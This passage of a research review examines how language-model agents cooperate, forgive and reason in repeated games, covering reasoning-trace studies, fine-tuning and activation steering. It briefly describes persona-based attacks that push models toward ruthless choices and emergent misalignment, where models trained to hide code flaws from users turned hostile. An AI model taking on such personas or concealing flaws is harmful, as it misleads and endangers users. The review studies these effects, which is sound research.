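In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) observed this kind of misreading as it happened. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, play 50 thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas against each of five fixed strategies. The model could see the last ten rounds, and its prompt gave a 70% chance of another round. The researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and measured how likely the model was at that point to name each type of opponent and to choose each move.

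| Opponent | Correctly identified: before → after reasoning | Probability of best move: before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped the model against four of the five opponents, including the always-defector, which it should withdraw from. The grim-trigger result makes the model look better than it is, because defecting becomes the best move once the model has provoked permanent retaliation. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperating is best, reasoning halved the model's chance of making the right move. As mutual defections filled the ten rounds the model could see, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect.

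In 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had named the opponent correctly earlier in the same trace. In one of these traces, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat for about seventeen sentences, until it returned to round three, where it had defected. It ruled out tit-for-tat within eight more sentences.

The error here is counting a partner's defections without considering what came before them. By the last ten rounds, the model gave tit-for-tat an average probability of 43%, above the roughly 32% at which a two-round test becomes worthwhile when there is a 70% chance of another round. But that average combines games in which the model recognised its opponent and cooperated with games in which it gave tit-for-tat almost no probability. Defecting makes sense for an agent that believes its opponent always defects, so a model that makes this mistake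 needs to identify its opponent better more than it needs to be more forgiving.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied only one model, with 14 billion parameters, but they found a reason to distrust word counts. They used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity is making more likely, whether or not the model writes them. In about 70% of rounds, words related to punishment showed up internally but never appeared in the trace, so a count of written words would miss them.

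### Do newer models have the same problem?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did.

Cooperation rates also changed over time. They fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose among Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. A company that upgrades its purchasing agent could therefore find that the new one negotiates very differently.

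Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated straight after its partner had cooperated or defected.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

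Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger, but these figures don't justify the name. Tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection either, yet it holds no grudges. A grudge would show in how a model treats a partner that has defected and then returned to cooperating, but the middle column combines such partners with others that never defected. The right-hand column includes partners that always defect, which an agent is right not to forgive. The labels are inconsistent, since GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro but is classed as a "strict reciprocator" along with most of the Claude models. The most capable models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

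The final round is more informative because the players knew it was the last. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in it, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. The two Gemini models apparently cooperate to gain later payoffs, while Claude must also cooperate for some other reason.

A model's behaviour in one experiment can be a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in practically every round of Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma when it had any history, but in Affonso's cooperation games it cooperated only 14% of the time even after its partner had cooperated. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never forgave a defection in Affonso's games, but it often did when the two sides could exchange apologies.

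Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) report that evidence in *From Apology to Action*. They tested four commercial models between August and October 2026. They told two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, learned what the other had decided, and made one more move. The table covers trials in which one copy had defected on the other and then apologised.

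| Model | Offender cooperated next | Wronged partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini copies that had defected almost always went back to cooperating, but their partners trusted them less than half the time. The partners may have been more distrustful than the evidence warranted, or they may have been retaliating for a single round, as tit-for-tat prescribes. The trials ended too soon to show whether they would have cooperated again. When both copies had defected and the first then apologised, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated in at least 99% of their next moves. Both models can evidently resume cooperating after a round of mutual defection, at least when they can talk about it.

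Partners that Claude had wronged cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one. But the models chose when to apologise, so the apology may not have caused the difference. Claude also seemed to keep track of who had apologised. After defecting on a cooperator, it apologised about 70% of the time if both sides had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had.

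Compensating a partner did not guarantee forgiveness. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. After defecting on a cooperator, GPT-5.5 took over points in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini did so in eight, and all 37 of those trials ended in mutual cooperation. Mistral took over points in all 30 trials, but its partner cooperated in only one. Claude reached mutual cooperation in three of the 14 trials in which it took over points and nine of the 16 in which it only apologised.

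Confusion may have caused some of the failures. In one exchange, a copy of Claude apologised and proposed that both sides "cooperate with OptionA", although Option A meant defecting. Both then defected, which might look like a grudge to someone who saw only the moves.

Neither study repeated the eighty-round experiment on these commercial models, and neither included the newest and strongest ones. So the results don't establish whether a long record of defections would trap commercial models as it trapped the open ones. But they do make it unlikely that all models hold on to past defections.

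Some models have the opposite fault. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026; not the Huynh who wrote the research on quarrels), six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool. If they fall short, they may lose everything they have kept. The researchers had each of five commercial models play with five scripted partners that never contributed. One player can't fill the pool, so anything the model put in was wasted.

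Some early contributions are reasonable, because the model had no information that its partners would never contribute. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed between 8 and 14 units and then stopped almost completely once the target was out of reach. Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B kept contributing. Qwen3-235B contributed about 30 units on average, 12 of them after the group could no longer reach the target. When it played with copies of itself, it contributed about 18.

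## Does training on forward-looking reasoning carry over to new games?

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning about one game. The trained model then cooperated more than 95% of the time in three other games, even when it could see eighty past rounds. High scores between copies of one model could come from either foresight or a habit of cooperating. Telling the two apart depends on what the training examples contained and who the trained model played against.

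### Selecting the examples

Liu and colleagues collected reasoning traces that six models had written while playing the public goods game, and narrowed them down in four steps.

1. A keyword search removed the roughly 28% of traces that had no forward-looking terms, such as "future", "signal" or "mutual benefit".
2. The researchers drew 12,000 of the remaining traces at random. Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a judge, scored each from 0 to 10 for how forward-looking it was, how coherent it was and how specifically it referred to the game's history. Only traces with at least 9, 9 and 7 stayed in, which left 5,124.
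3. A word count kept the 4,285 traces that had more forward-looking terms than history-following ones.
4. To limit near-duplicates, the researchers kept at most three traces with the same first fifty characters. That left 1,843, of which they used 1,751 for training and 92 for checking progress.

None of these steps used the trace's final move, because the aim was to teach a style of reasoning, not an action. But 98% of the selected traces ended in cooperation, so only about 35 training examples can have ended in defection.

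The selection seems to have produced much of this imbalance. Averaged over all history lengths, the seven models in the main experiments contributed in roughly 60% of their public goods moves. If the original traces had a similar mix, a trace that ended in cooperation was about thirty times as likely to be selected as one that ended in defection. Foresight may favour contributing in this game, but the list of forward-looking terms also includes the stems of "maintain cooperation" and "continue cooperating", and the move that follows those phrases is almost certainly to contribute.

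The word count also penalizes sensible conditional plans. In one trace that Liu and colleagues quote, GPT-OSS-20B plans to defect while the other two players defect and to contribute once both of them contribute, to avoid "being exploited". This plan resembles tit-for-tat and would be reasonable for a purchasing agent. But the quoted passage has one forward-looking term ("reciprocate") and one history-following term ("exploited"), so it would have failed the third step.

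### Training the adapter

Mistral-7B was a natural choice for the experiment because its cooperation had fallen with longer histories in all four games. Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for it. For each example, the model had to predict the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training reduced this loss:

loss = (1/B) Σᵢ wᵢ · (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (−log pᵢₜ)

Here pᵢₜ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position t of example i, so the loss is large when the model gave the correct tokens low probability. Dividing by Tᵢ, the number of tokens in the example, stops long traces from dominating. B is the number of examples in a batch. The weight wᵢ is the judge's forward-looking score times its history score, divided by 100. After filtering, these weights could only range from 0.63 to 1, so they made little difference. With 16 examples per update and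 three passes through the data, training took about 330 updates.

Liu and colleagues don't mention removing the final moves from the traces, so the model probably learned to reproduce those moves along with the reasoning. They acknowledge that their design "reduces, but does not eliminate" the possibility that the model only learned which action to choose. They present the experiment as a test of their explanation for the loss of cooperation, not as a practical remedy.

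### Results in four games

| Cooperation (%) | Untrained, 2 rounds visible | Trained, 2 rounds | Untrained, 80 rounds | Trained, 80 rounds | Untrained, 80 rounds, no written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (training game) | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 | 18.1 |
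| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 | 44.9 |

The last column shows that the untrained model already cooperated every time in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma when it chose a move without reasoning first. In those games, the adapter may only have kept the model from abandoning its default move when it reasoned. The traveler's dilemma and the trust game are better evidence of transfer, because the untrained model cooperated less than half the time in both, with or without reasoning.

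Early cooperation could explain some of the improvement, but the adapter must have done more than make the first rounds cooperative. Two copies that start by cooperating fill the visible record with cooperation, which makes further cooperation more likely. But when Liu and colleagues gave untrained Mistral-7B a record with 78 invented rounds of cooperation, it cooperated only 45% of the time in the trust game and 52% in the traveler's dilemma.

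The traveler's dilemma results were also unstable. With 5, 20 or 40 rounds visible, one or two of every eight runs collapsed into a race to undercut the other player, which lowered average cooperation to 82%, 74% and 86%. The averages and spreads are consistent with four collapses in 24 runs, most with cooperation close to zero, below the untrained model's 17% to 25%. The 95.9% average with 80 rounds visible may be partly luck, because if one run in six collapses, a set of eight runs would have no collapses 23% of the time.

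Liu and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the model's general abilities. Its score rose from 33.0% to 35.4% on school mathematics problems and fell from 48.9% to 48.2% on trivia questions. It also fell slightly on two programming tests, from 34.2% to 33.8% on one and from 2.4% to 1.8% on the other, where the drop was a single problem. These results show that the adapter didn't seriously damage the model's general abilities, but the tests don't measure whether the model is gullible.

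### What the new games rule out

Liu and colleagues argue that the adapter taught a transferable way of reasoning, because the model cooperated in games with different rules and move labels. A0 means contributing in the public goods game, but in the traveler's dilemma it is the lowest claim, which is full defection, and cooperating means choosing A3. A model that had only memorised "answer A0" would have defected in the traveler's dilemma.

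This argument works for the traveler's dilemma but not for the other two games. The paper's main text describes the prisoner's dilemma as using the labels "Option A/B", which never appeared in training, but under the rules in its appendix, A0 means cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game as well. A leaning towards A0 would have raised cooperation in both. It might also have contributed to the collapses in the traveler's dilemma, where players who keep undercutting each other end up at A0.

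Even with memorised labels ruled out, the model could have learned a rule such as "choose the move that would be best if everyone chose it". That rule gives the cooperative move in all four games without requiring any prediction about the partner. The four games also share general instructions and a 99% chance of another round, so the adapter transferred to new payoffs in a setting that hardly changed.

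The collapses fit neither explanation well. An agent that always cooperates would never join a race to undercut, so the trained model must respond to its partner's moves at least some of the time. But a far-sighted agent would try to end the race. Claiming 5 against a partner that claims 2 earns nothing instead of 2 points, so trying it for two rounds would lose 4 points, while restoring cooperation would gain 3 points a round for an expected hundred rounds. The trained model seems to have kept some of its old tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the record.

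In the trust game, with two rounds visible, the trained copies defected in about 8% of their moves, and this rate varied little between runs. Two tit-for-tat players that occasionally defected by mistake would end up cooperating only half the time, so the trained copies were probably forgiving most defections. This works well between two copies of a friendly agent, but a dishonest supplier could exploit it.

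### A habit of cooperating also transfers

Transfer to new games isn't strong evidence that a model has learned foresight, because other behaviors can transfer too. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports wide transfer from training that deliberately taught a model to keep cooperating after being exploited.

Hsing and colleagues used a training game in which two teams of five each vote to cooperate or defect. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. A larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote persuasive arguments for cooperating, and was instructed to stick to its principles even if the other team took advantage. The researchers discarded arguments based on retaliation or purely on outcomes, and trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-14B on the rest.

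They then moved the trained model to Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents gather sugar and spice, trade in pairs and starve if they run out of either. An agent can break its promise after agreeing to a trade, and every agent had instructions to exploit the others. Even so, 91.5% of interactions between trained agents ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% between untrained ones. Among the trained agents, 85% of deaths were from old age rather than starvation, compared with 13% among the untrained.

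Sugarscape differs from the training game much more than the trust game differs from the public goods game. A habit of cooperating can evidently carry over at least as far as Liu and colleagues' adapter had to, so transfer alone is poor evidence of foresight. The comparison is imperfect because the training arguments included some foresight. One example weighs a gain of 6 points now against lost trust in the remaining rounds.

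Hsing and colleagues also ran two controls that the Mistral experiment lacks. The first used the same training recipe on 10,607 examples of general reasoning. A team of five agents trained this way cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 24.8% for untrained teams and 95.6% for teams of five with the cooperative training, so practice at reasoning was evidently not enough. In the second, Kimi-K2 wrote arguments for defecting, and placing one agent trained on them among untrained Llama agents cut cooperation from 62% to 13%. The behavior the examples supported made the difference, but neither control can separate the effect of foresight from that of cooperative content, because neither varied one while holding the other fixed.

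Those cooperative teams may have scored much lower because they cooperated. Hsing and colleagues write that the opposing team in their main experiments always defected. Some rounds count extra, so a team that always cooperates against such an opponent finishes on −150, compared with −75 if it always defects. However, they also report a combined score of zero for teams that cooperated half the time, which is impossible against a team that always defects. The opponents must have behaved differently in at least some of the experiments.

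### Partners that exploit

In the games Liu and colleagues report, the trained model played only copies of itself, never a partner that was trying to exploit it. Their tests with unequal memories and invented records used untrained models. No later study seems to have tested the trained model against defectors, so it is not known whether it would keep paying a supplier that always cheats.

The closest available test used a prompt instead of training. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) reminded models that the best move for a single round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. The models played thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas against partners that followed fixed rules. Generous partners always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. Extortionate partners cooperated only sometimes after the model cooperated, and never after it defected.

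Qwen3-8B cooperated with generous partners 53 percentage points more often than with extortionate ones, and a reminder to look ahead widened the gap to 80 points. With the reminder, the model kept cooperating with generous partners for longer, while its cooperation with extortionate partners collapsed quickly with or without it. The reminder can evidently make a model more cooperative without making it cooperate indiscriminately. But Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones, by 12 points without the reminder and 10 with it.

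Jung and colleagues count a large gap as a success, but Qwen3-8B scored lower because it refused to cooperate with the extortionate partners. The harsher of these partners cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after defecting on a cooperator. An agent that always cooperates with it averages about 1.9 points a round, while the partner averages 3.7. If the agent always defects, both get 1. If a partner could learn, refusing might get it to offer better terms, but these partners couldn't. An agent that looked ahead and cared only about its own score would have cooperated with them.

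The result also may not carry over to training. A reminder doesn't change the model's weights, so it preserves whatever the model has learned about hostile partners. Training on 1,751 traces that nearly all end in cooperation could weaken what it has learned.

### Controls that would separate foresight from habit

Without any new training, researchers could pair the existing adapter with a partner that always defects and then with one that plays tit-for-tat, to see whether it treats them differently. They could also ask it to choose moves without writing out its reasoning. Untrained Mistral-7B cooperated 18% of the time in the traveler's dilemma under that condition. If the trained version cooperates 95% of the time, the adapter has changed the model's default move, and the model doesn't need to write about the future to cooperate.

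Changing one number in the prompt would create games where an agent that looks ahead should defect. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 25% in the traveler's dilemma, 50% in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 62.5% in the trust game. If the prompt gave a 10% chance instead of 99%, an agent that reasoned about its future payoffs would defect in all four games, while a habitual cooperator would keep cooperating. A public goods game in which the pot shrinks by a tenth would be an even simpler test, because contributing would leave everyone worse off even if all three players did it.

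Sentence-by-sentence measurements like those of Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube could test whether the reasoning drives the choice. In one of their games against a partner that always cooperated, the model's chance of defecting rose sharply once it had identified the partner, as a selfish planner's would. If the adapter taught foresight, the model's chance of cooperating should rise and fall with its prediction about the partner, whereas if it taught a habit, that chance should be near 100% before the first sentence.

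Other controls need new training sets, matched with the original for game, size, length and source models. One set would contain forward-looking traces that end in defection when defection is justified. Models could produce these by playing the public goods game with two scripted free-riders. A good trace might test the partners for a round or two, then stop contributing because giving more would lose points and bring no later benefit. The judge that selects traces would need to count "they will exploit me next week" as a thought about the future. Mixing these traces with cooperative ones from games with reciprocating partners would reward predicting the partner's behaviour, since no single move would suit every example.

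A matching set of traces would also end in cooperation but would justify it without mentioning later rounds, for example on the grounds that contributing is fair or kind. If a model trained on these traces cooperated just as widely in new games, the forward-looking reasoning in the original examples would have added nothing to the transfer.

Prompts can also encourage foresight without mentioning cooperation. *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (2025) adapts statements from a psychological questionnaire, such as one about acting now for results that may take years. The statements it quotes mention neither partners nor cooperation. Agents given these prompts used a shared resource more sustainably. Restraint and foresight lead to the same behavior in that task, so the result is ambiguous in the same way, but the wording could help build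 a cleaner training set.

Too many examples of defection could cause the opposite problem. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that a curriculum weighted towards games where defection is the equilibrium can produce "learned pessimism". A model trained on justified defection would need testing with reciprocating partners as well as hostile ones. If it gave up on the supplier that slipped in round twelve as well as the one that always cheats, it would have learned to defect out of habit.

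## Do other trained social traits and time preferences hold outside their training?

Trained social behaviour often carries over to new games, but sometimes as a cruder habit than the trainers intended. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), a model trained to maximise the two players' combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma kept cooperating in a new game where both would have earned more by defecting.

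### Rewards for moral behaviour

Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-2B, a small model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mainly against a tit-for-tat opponent. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. The model saw only the previous round and answered only with action1 to cooperate or action2 to defect. Different copies received different rewards.

| Type of reward | Reward for the move in round *t* |
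|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff in round *t* |
| Deontological (follow a rule) | −3 for defecting if the partner cooperated in round *t* − 1, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian (maximise the total) | own payoff + partner's payoff in round *t* |
| Selfish and deontological | own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the rule |

The selfish agent learned to defect against tit-for-tat, even though always cooperating earns 15 points over five rounds that start from cooperation, while always defecting earns 8. The agent had apparently learned to maximise the current round's payoff, so playing a repeated game for points doesn't necessarily teach foresight.

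The deontological agent almost never defected on a partner that had just cooperated. Its rule allowed it to defect on defectors, and in later tests it mostly defected on them.

The utilitarian reward encourages cooperation with everyone, because cooperating raises the total payoff from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. A purchasing agent that learned this perfectly would pay a supplier every week even if the supplier kept cheating.

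The researchers then tested the agents in four other games against an opponent that moved at random. The deontological agent kept to its rule in nearly every case, and the utilitarian agent cooperated nearly every time. But in three of those games, cooperating gives the highest or joint-highest expected total against this opponent, so the results can't distinguish concern for the total from a habit of cooperating. In the fourth, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 4, and mismatched moves give both nothing. The utilitarian agent cooperated there too, although defecting has the higher expected total and is therefore the better choice by its own standard.

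The move labels are another reason to doubt how much transferred. The new games used action3 and action4, but cooperation still had the lower number. Swapping the meanings of action1 and action2 changed the agents' behaviour. The agents also tended to follow their trained pattern when a prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs. A preference for the lower number could therefore explain some of the transfer, just as a preference for the label A0 could with Liu and colleagues' forward-looking adapter.

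Tennant and colleagues also tried to reverse selfish training. They rewarded agents for their own payoff for 500 training episodes, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The agents became more cooperative, but at the end of training they still cooperated less than agents that had received moral rewards throughout. In later tests the two groups played similarly. The researchers didn't try the opposite order, but a cooperative habit might be just as easy to overwrite.

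### Hostile personas

An agent also has to keep its outlook when someone tries to talk it into a different one. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained three larger models on the prisoner's dilemma and then gave them written dilemmas, such as whether to sell medicine to a poor family or a rich customer. Some prompts also told the model to adopt a persona that rejected ethics.

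Singh compared two kinds of moral reward. One scored the agent's moves, as the deontological reward did, and the other scored its reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, the reward for moves removed about three-quarters of the damage that the personas did to the untrained model's choices across 205 dilemmas, and the reward for reasoning removed over four-fifths. Random rewards removed almost none, even when the agents had met hostile personas during training.

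Telling the agent to play a named fictional character still did considerable harm. This attack succeeded completely against the smaller Gemma model, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The large effect of the reward for moves is hard to explain. The large Gemma model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so only 10 of 3,040 training samples earned a positive moral reward. Singh acknowledges that another rare reward, with no moral content, might have worked as well. The evidence that moral content mattered is stronger for the reward for reasoning, because the random rewards covered the same range and arrived just as often.

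The training that gave this protection also lowered accuracy on a standard ethics test, from 78% for the untrained model to about 67% for the trained models.

All the personas pushed the agent towards ruthlessness, whereas a dishonest supplier would probably try to make a purchasing agent more trusting. Singh's results don't show whether a morally trained agent would resist such an attempt. The study also left out the utilitarian reward, so it doesn't cover agents trained to cooperate with everyone.

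### Training on a utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised training instead. They wrote down what an agent should value, calculated its best choices, and trained GPT-4o to imitate the calculations. The formula was

utility = (1 − κ) × E + κ × M.

E is the agent's expected payoff given its beliefs about the partner, and M is what it would earn if the partner followed the same strategy. The self-interested agent had a κ of 0. The moral agent had a κ of 0.5, so it weighted E and M equally.

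Each agent learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The examples assumed that partners would cooperate at the same rates as people in an earlier experiment: 33% when moving first, 28% after the other player cooperated and 11% after the other player defected.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the moral agent's best plan is to cooperate when it moves first and copy the other player's move when it moves second. This plan scores about 2.1 averaged over the two roles, compared with 1.4 for always defecting. It resembles tit-for-tat even though the game has no later rounds, so an agent can learn to cooperate conditionally without looking ahead.

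The researchers then tested both agents in the training game and in two others. In their trust game, one player can invest and the other either shares the proceeds or keeps them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points, and both get only 10 if the other player refuses an uneven offer.

| Choice | Untrained GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | Pure self-interest |
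|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 97% | 100% | 98% | depends on beliefs |
| Prisoner's dilemma: return cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trust game: share the proceeds | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an uneven offer | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

The self-interested agent learned the second player's role in the training game perfectly, but didn't apply the same principle elsewhere. It shared the proceeds more than half the time, although keeping them always earned it more. It also refused every offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with 10. Untrained GPT-4o accepted that offer 54% of the time, so the training made the model less likely to choose the larger payoff here.

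The agent also cooperated every time it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even though its stated beliefs about its partner made defecting the better choice. Lu and colleagues suggest this came from the training set, which contained many games where cooperating first was best. The agent seems to have learned the usual answer along with the reasoning.

The moral agent did respond to payoffs in the training game. It returned cooperation every time under five of the six sets of payoffs, but only 32% of the time under the sixth. Only the sixth set gave a pair more in total when one player exploited the other (90 + 10) than when both cooperated (45 + 45), so returning cooperation was no longer the best rule for everyone to follow. Untrained GPT-4o still returned cooperation 90% of the time under that set.

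The researchers also tested both agents on dilemmas about self-driving cars, which are far from the training game. Both approved of saving the greater number of people. The self-interested agent was less willing to buy such a car if it might sacrifice family members, while the moral agent's answers didn't change. These differences match what the formula suggests.

The pricing results are harder to explain if the moral agent was asking "what if everyone did this?" Each agent set prices for one of two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested agent charged the competitive price and the moral agent charged well below it. If both firms charged the same price, each would earn most at the monopoly price, so asking that question should push the moral agent's price up. The training may have given it a more general idea of good behaviour, such as not overcharging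 customers.

### Cooperation that depends on the words

How often some models cooperate depends on what the moves are called. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play fifty-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The three larger models cooperated in every round when asked to give only their move. Removing the game's name or rescaling its payoffs made little difference. But when the researchers also replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%.

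To see how this happens, they estimated which move a model would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the four, favoured defecting for roughly the first three-quarters of its layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, but the last layer cut it to 39%. The late rise disappeared when the moves had neutral names. The researchers could move the probability of cooperating anywhere from zero to about 93% by adjusting one internal signal at one layer.

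Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the last-layer cut explains which models cooperate. Their own results for Llama-3-70B don't fit this. The model ended at 82% in favour of cooperating on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but it almost always defected in actual games with such reasoning.

The larger models cooperated by default but defected when paired with the 8B model, which nearly always defected. Still, a purchasing agent is more likely to choose between "pay in full" and "withhold payment" than between "cooperate" and "defect", so its developers can't assume that cooperation in a named prisoner's dilemma will carry over. A test of any trained disposition should change the names of the moves as well as the payoffs.

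### Steering a model towards the long term

Researchers can also change a model's time preference without retraining it. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B as it processed short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions. One pair of answers about a project was "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They then subtracted one average from the other:

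d = (average for long-term answers) − (average for short-term answers).

The result is a direction *d* in the space of activations. Steering the model means adding a multiple of *d* while it writes to push it towards the long term, or subtracting one to push it towards the short term.

They tested the steered model on choices they hadn't used in this process. Each choice was between a sum of money now and an equal or larger sum later, with delays ranging from an hour to ten years. The table gives the results for the strongest steering at one layer.

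| Steering | Average later sum needed to match $1 now | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | $8.34 | 36% |
| None | $2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | $1.12 | 80% |

The gap was widest at ten years, where the model steered towards the short term needed more than 56 times as much money to wait as the one steered towards the long term. Adding a random direction of the same size had smaller and inconsistent effects.

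The direction may encode more than time preference, since Mráz and Shenk note that the long-term answers also tended to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, while the short-term ones were more practical and reactive. The money questions asked what the user should choose, so the results concern the model's advice and may not show how it would act for itself.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar direction in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Steering along it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

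The models tested were also more patient than people, even without steering. With delays measured in days, *k*, the steepness of the discounting curve, was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models. A payment of $100 due in 100 days would therefore be worth about $43 today to a typical person and more than $67 to the models.

But a patient model can still plan badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave it a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger one about half the time. Its answer depended mainly on the order of the options. Several of the strongest commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

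A purchasing agent could make the same mistake with a supplier. If its contract ends in six months, goodwill that will take years to produce any benefit is worth nothing to it, however patient it is.

### Is a more patient model more forgiving?

Neither steering study tested forgiveness or had the model play a repeated game, so they don't answer this question. Repeated-game theory gives a mixed prediction, because greater patience is a reason to test a doubtful partner but not to keep cooperating with one that fails.

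Patience could even make an agent stricter. Withholding payment may leave the purchasing agent worse off this week but deter the supplier from cheating for months afterwards, and an agent that gives more weight to those months has more reason to withhold payment.

Researchers could measure both traits by steering a model while it plays a repeated game, using neutral names for the moves. They could pair it with a tit-for-tat partner that has defected once by mistake and with a partner that always defects. If steering towards the long term made the model restore cooperation with the first partner but still stop cooperating with the second, its patience would be affecting how it judges partners. If it cooperated more with both, steering would probably have made it more agreeable. Researchers would also need to check its choices about money in the same session, because patience about money may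 not carry over to other decisions, in models or in people.

### When narrow training spreads

Training sometimes spreads much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

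The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the apparent reason for writing it must have mattered. Examples of cooperation might also teach different lessons depending on the reasons included in them. An agent that reads "I'll pay because this supplier has kept its promises" could learn to check a supplier's record, while one that reads only "I'll pay because cooperation is best" has no reason to.

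Good behaviour can also generalise beyond its training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at traits such as truthfulness broadly improved results on alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, which also became more resistant to hostile personas. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was too poor to help them or because newer models had less room to improve.

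Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where each reply becomes more common in proportion to its reward,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

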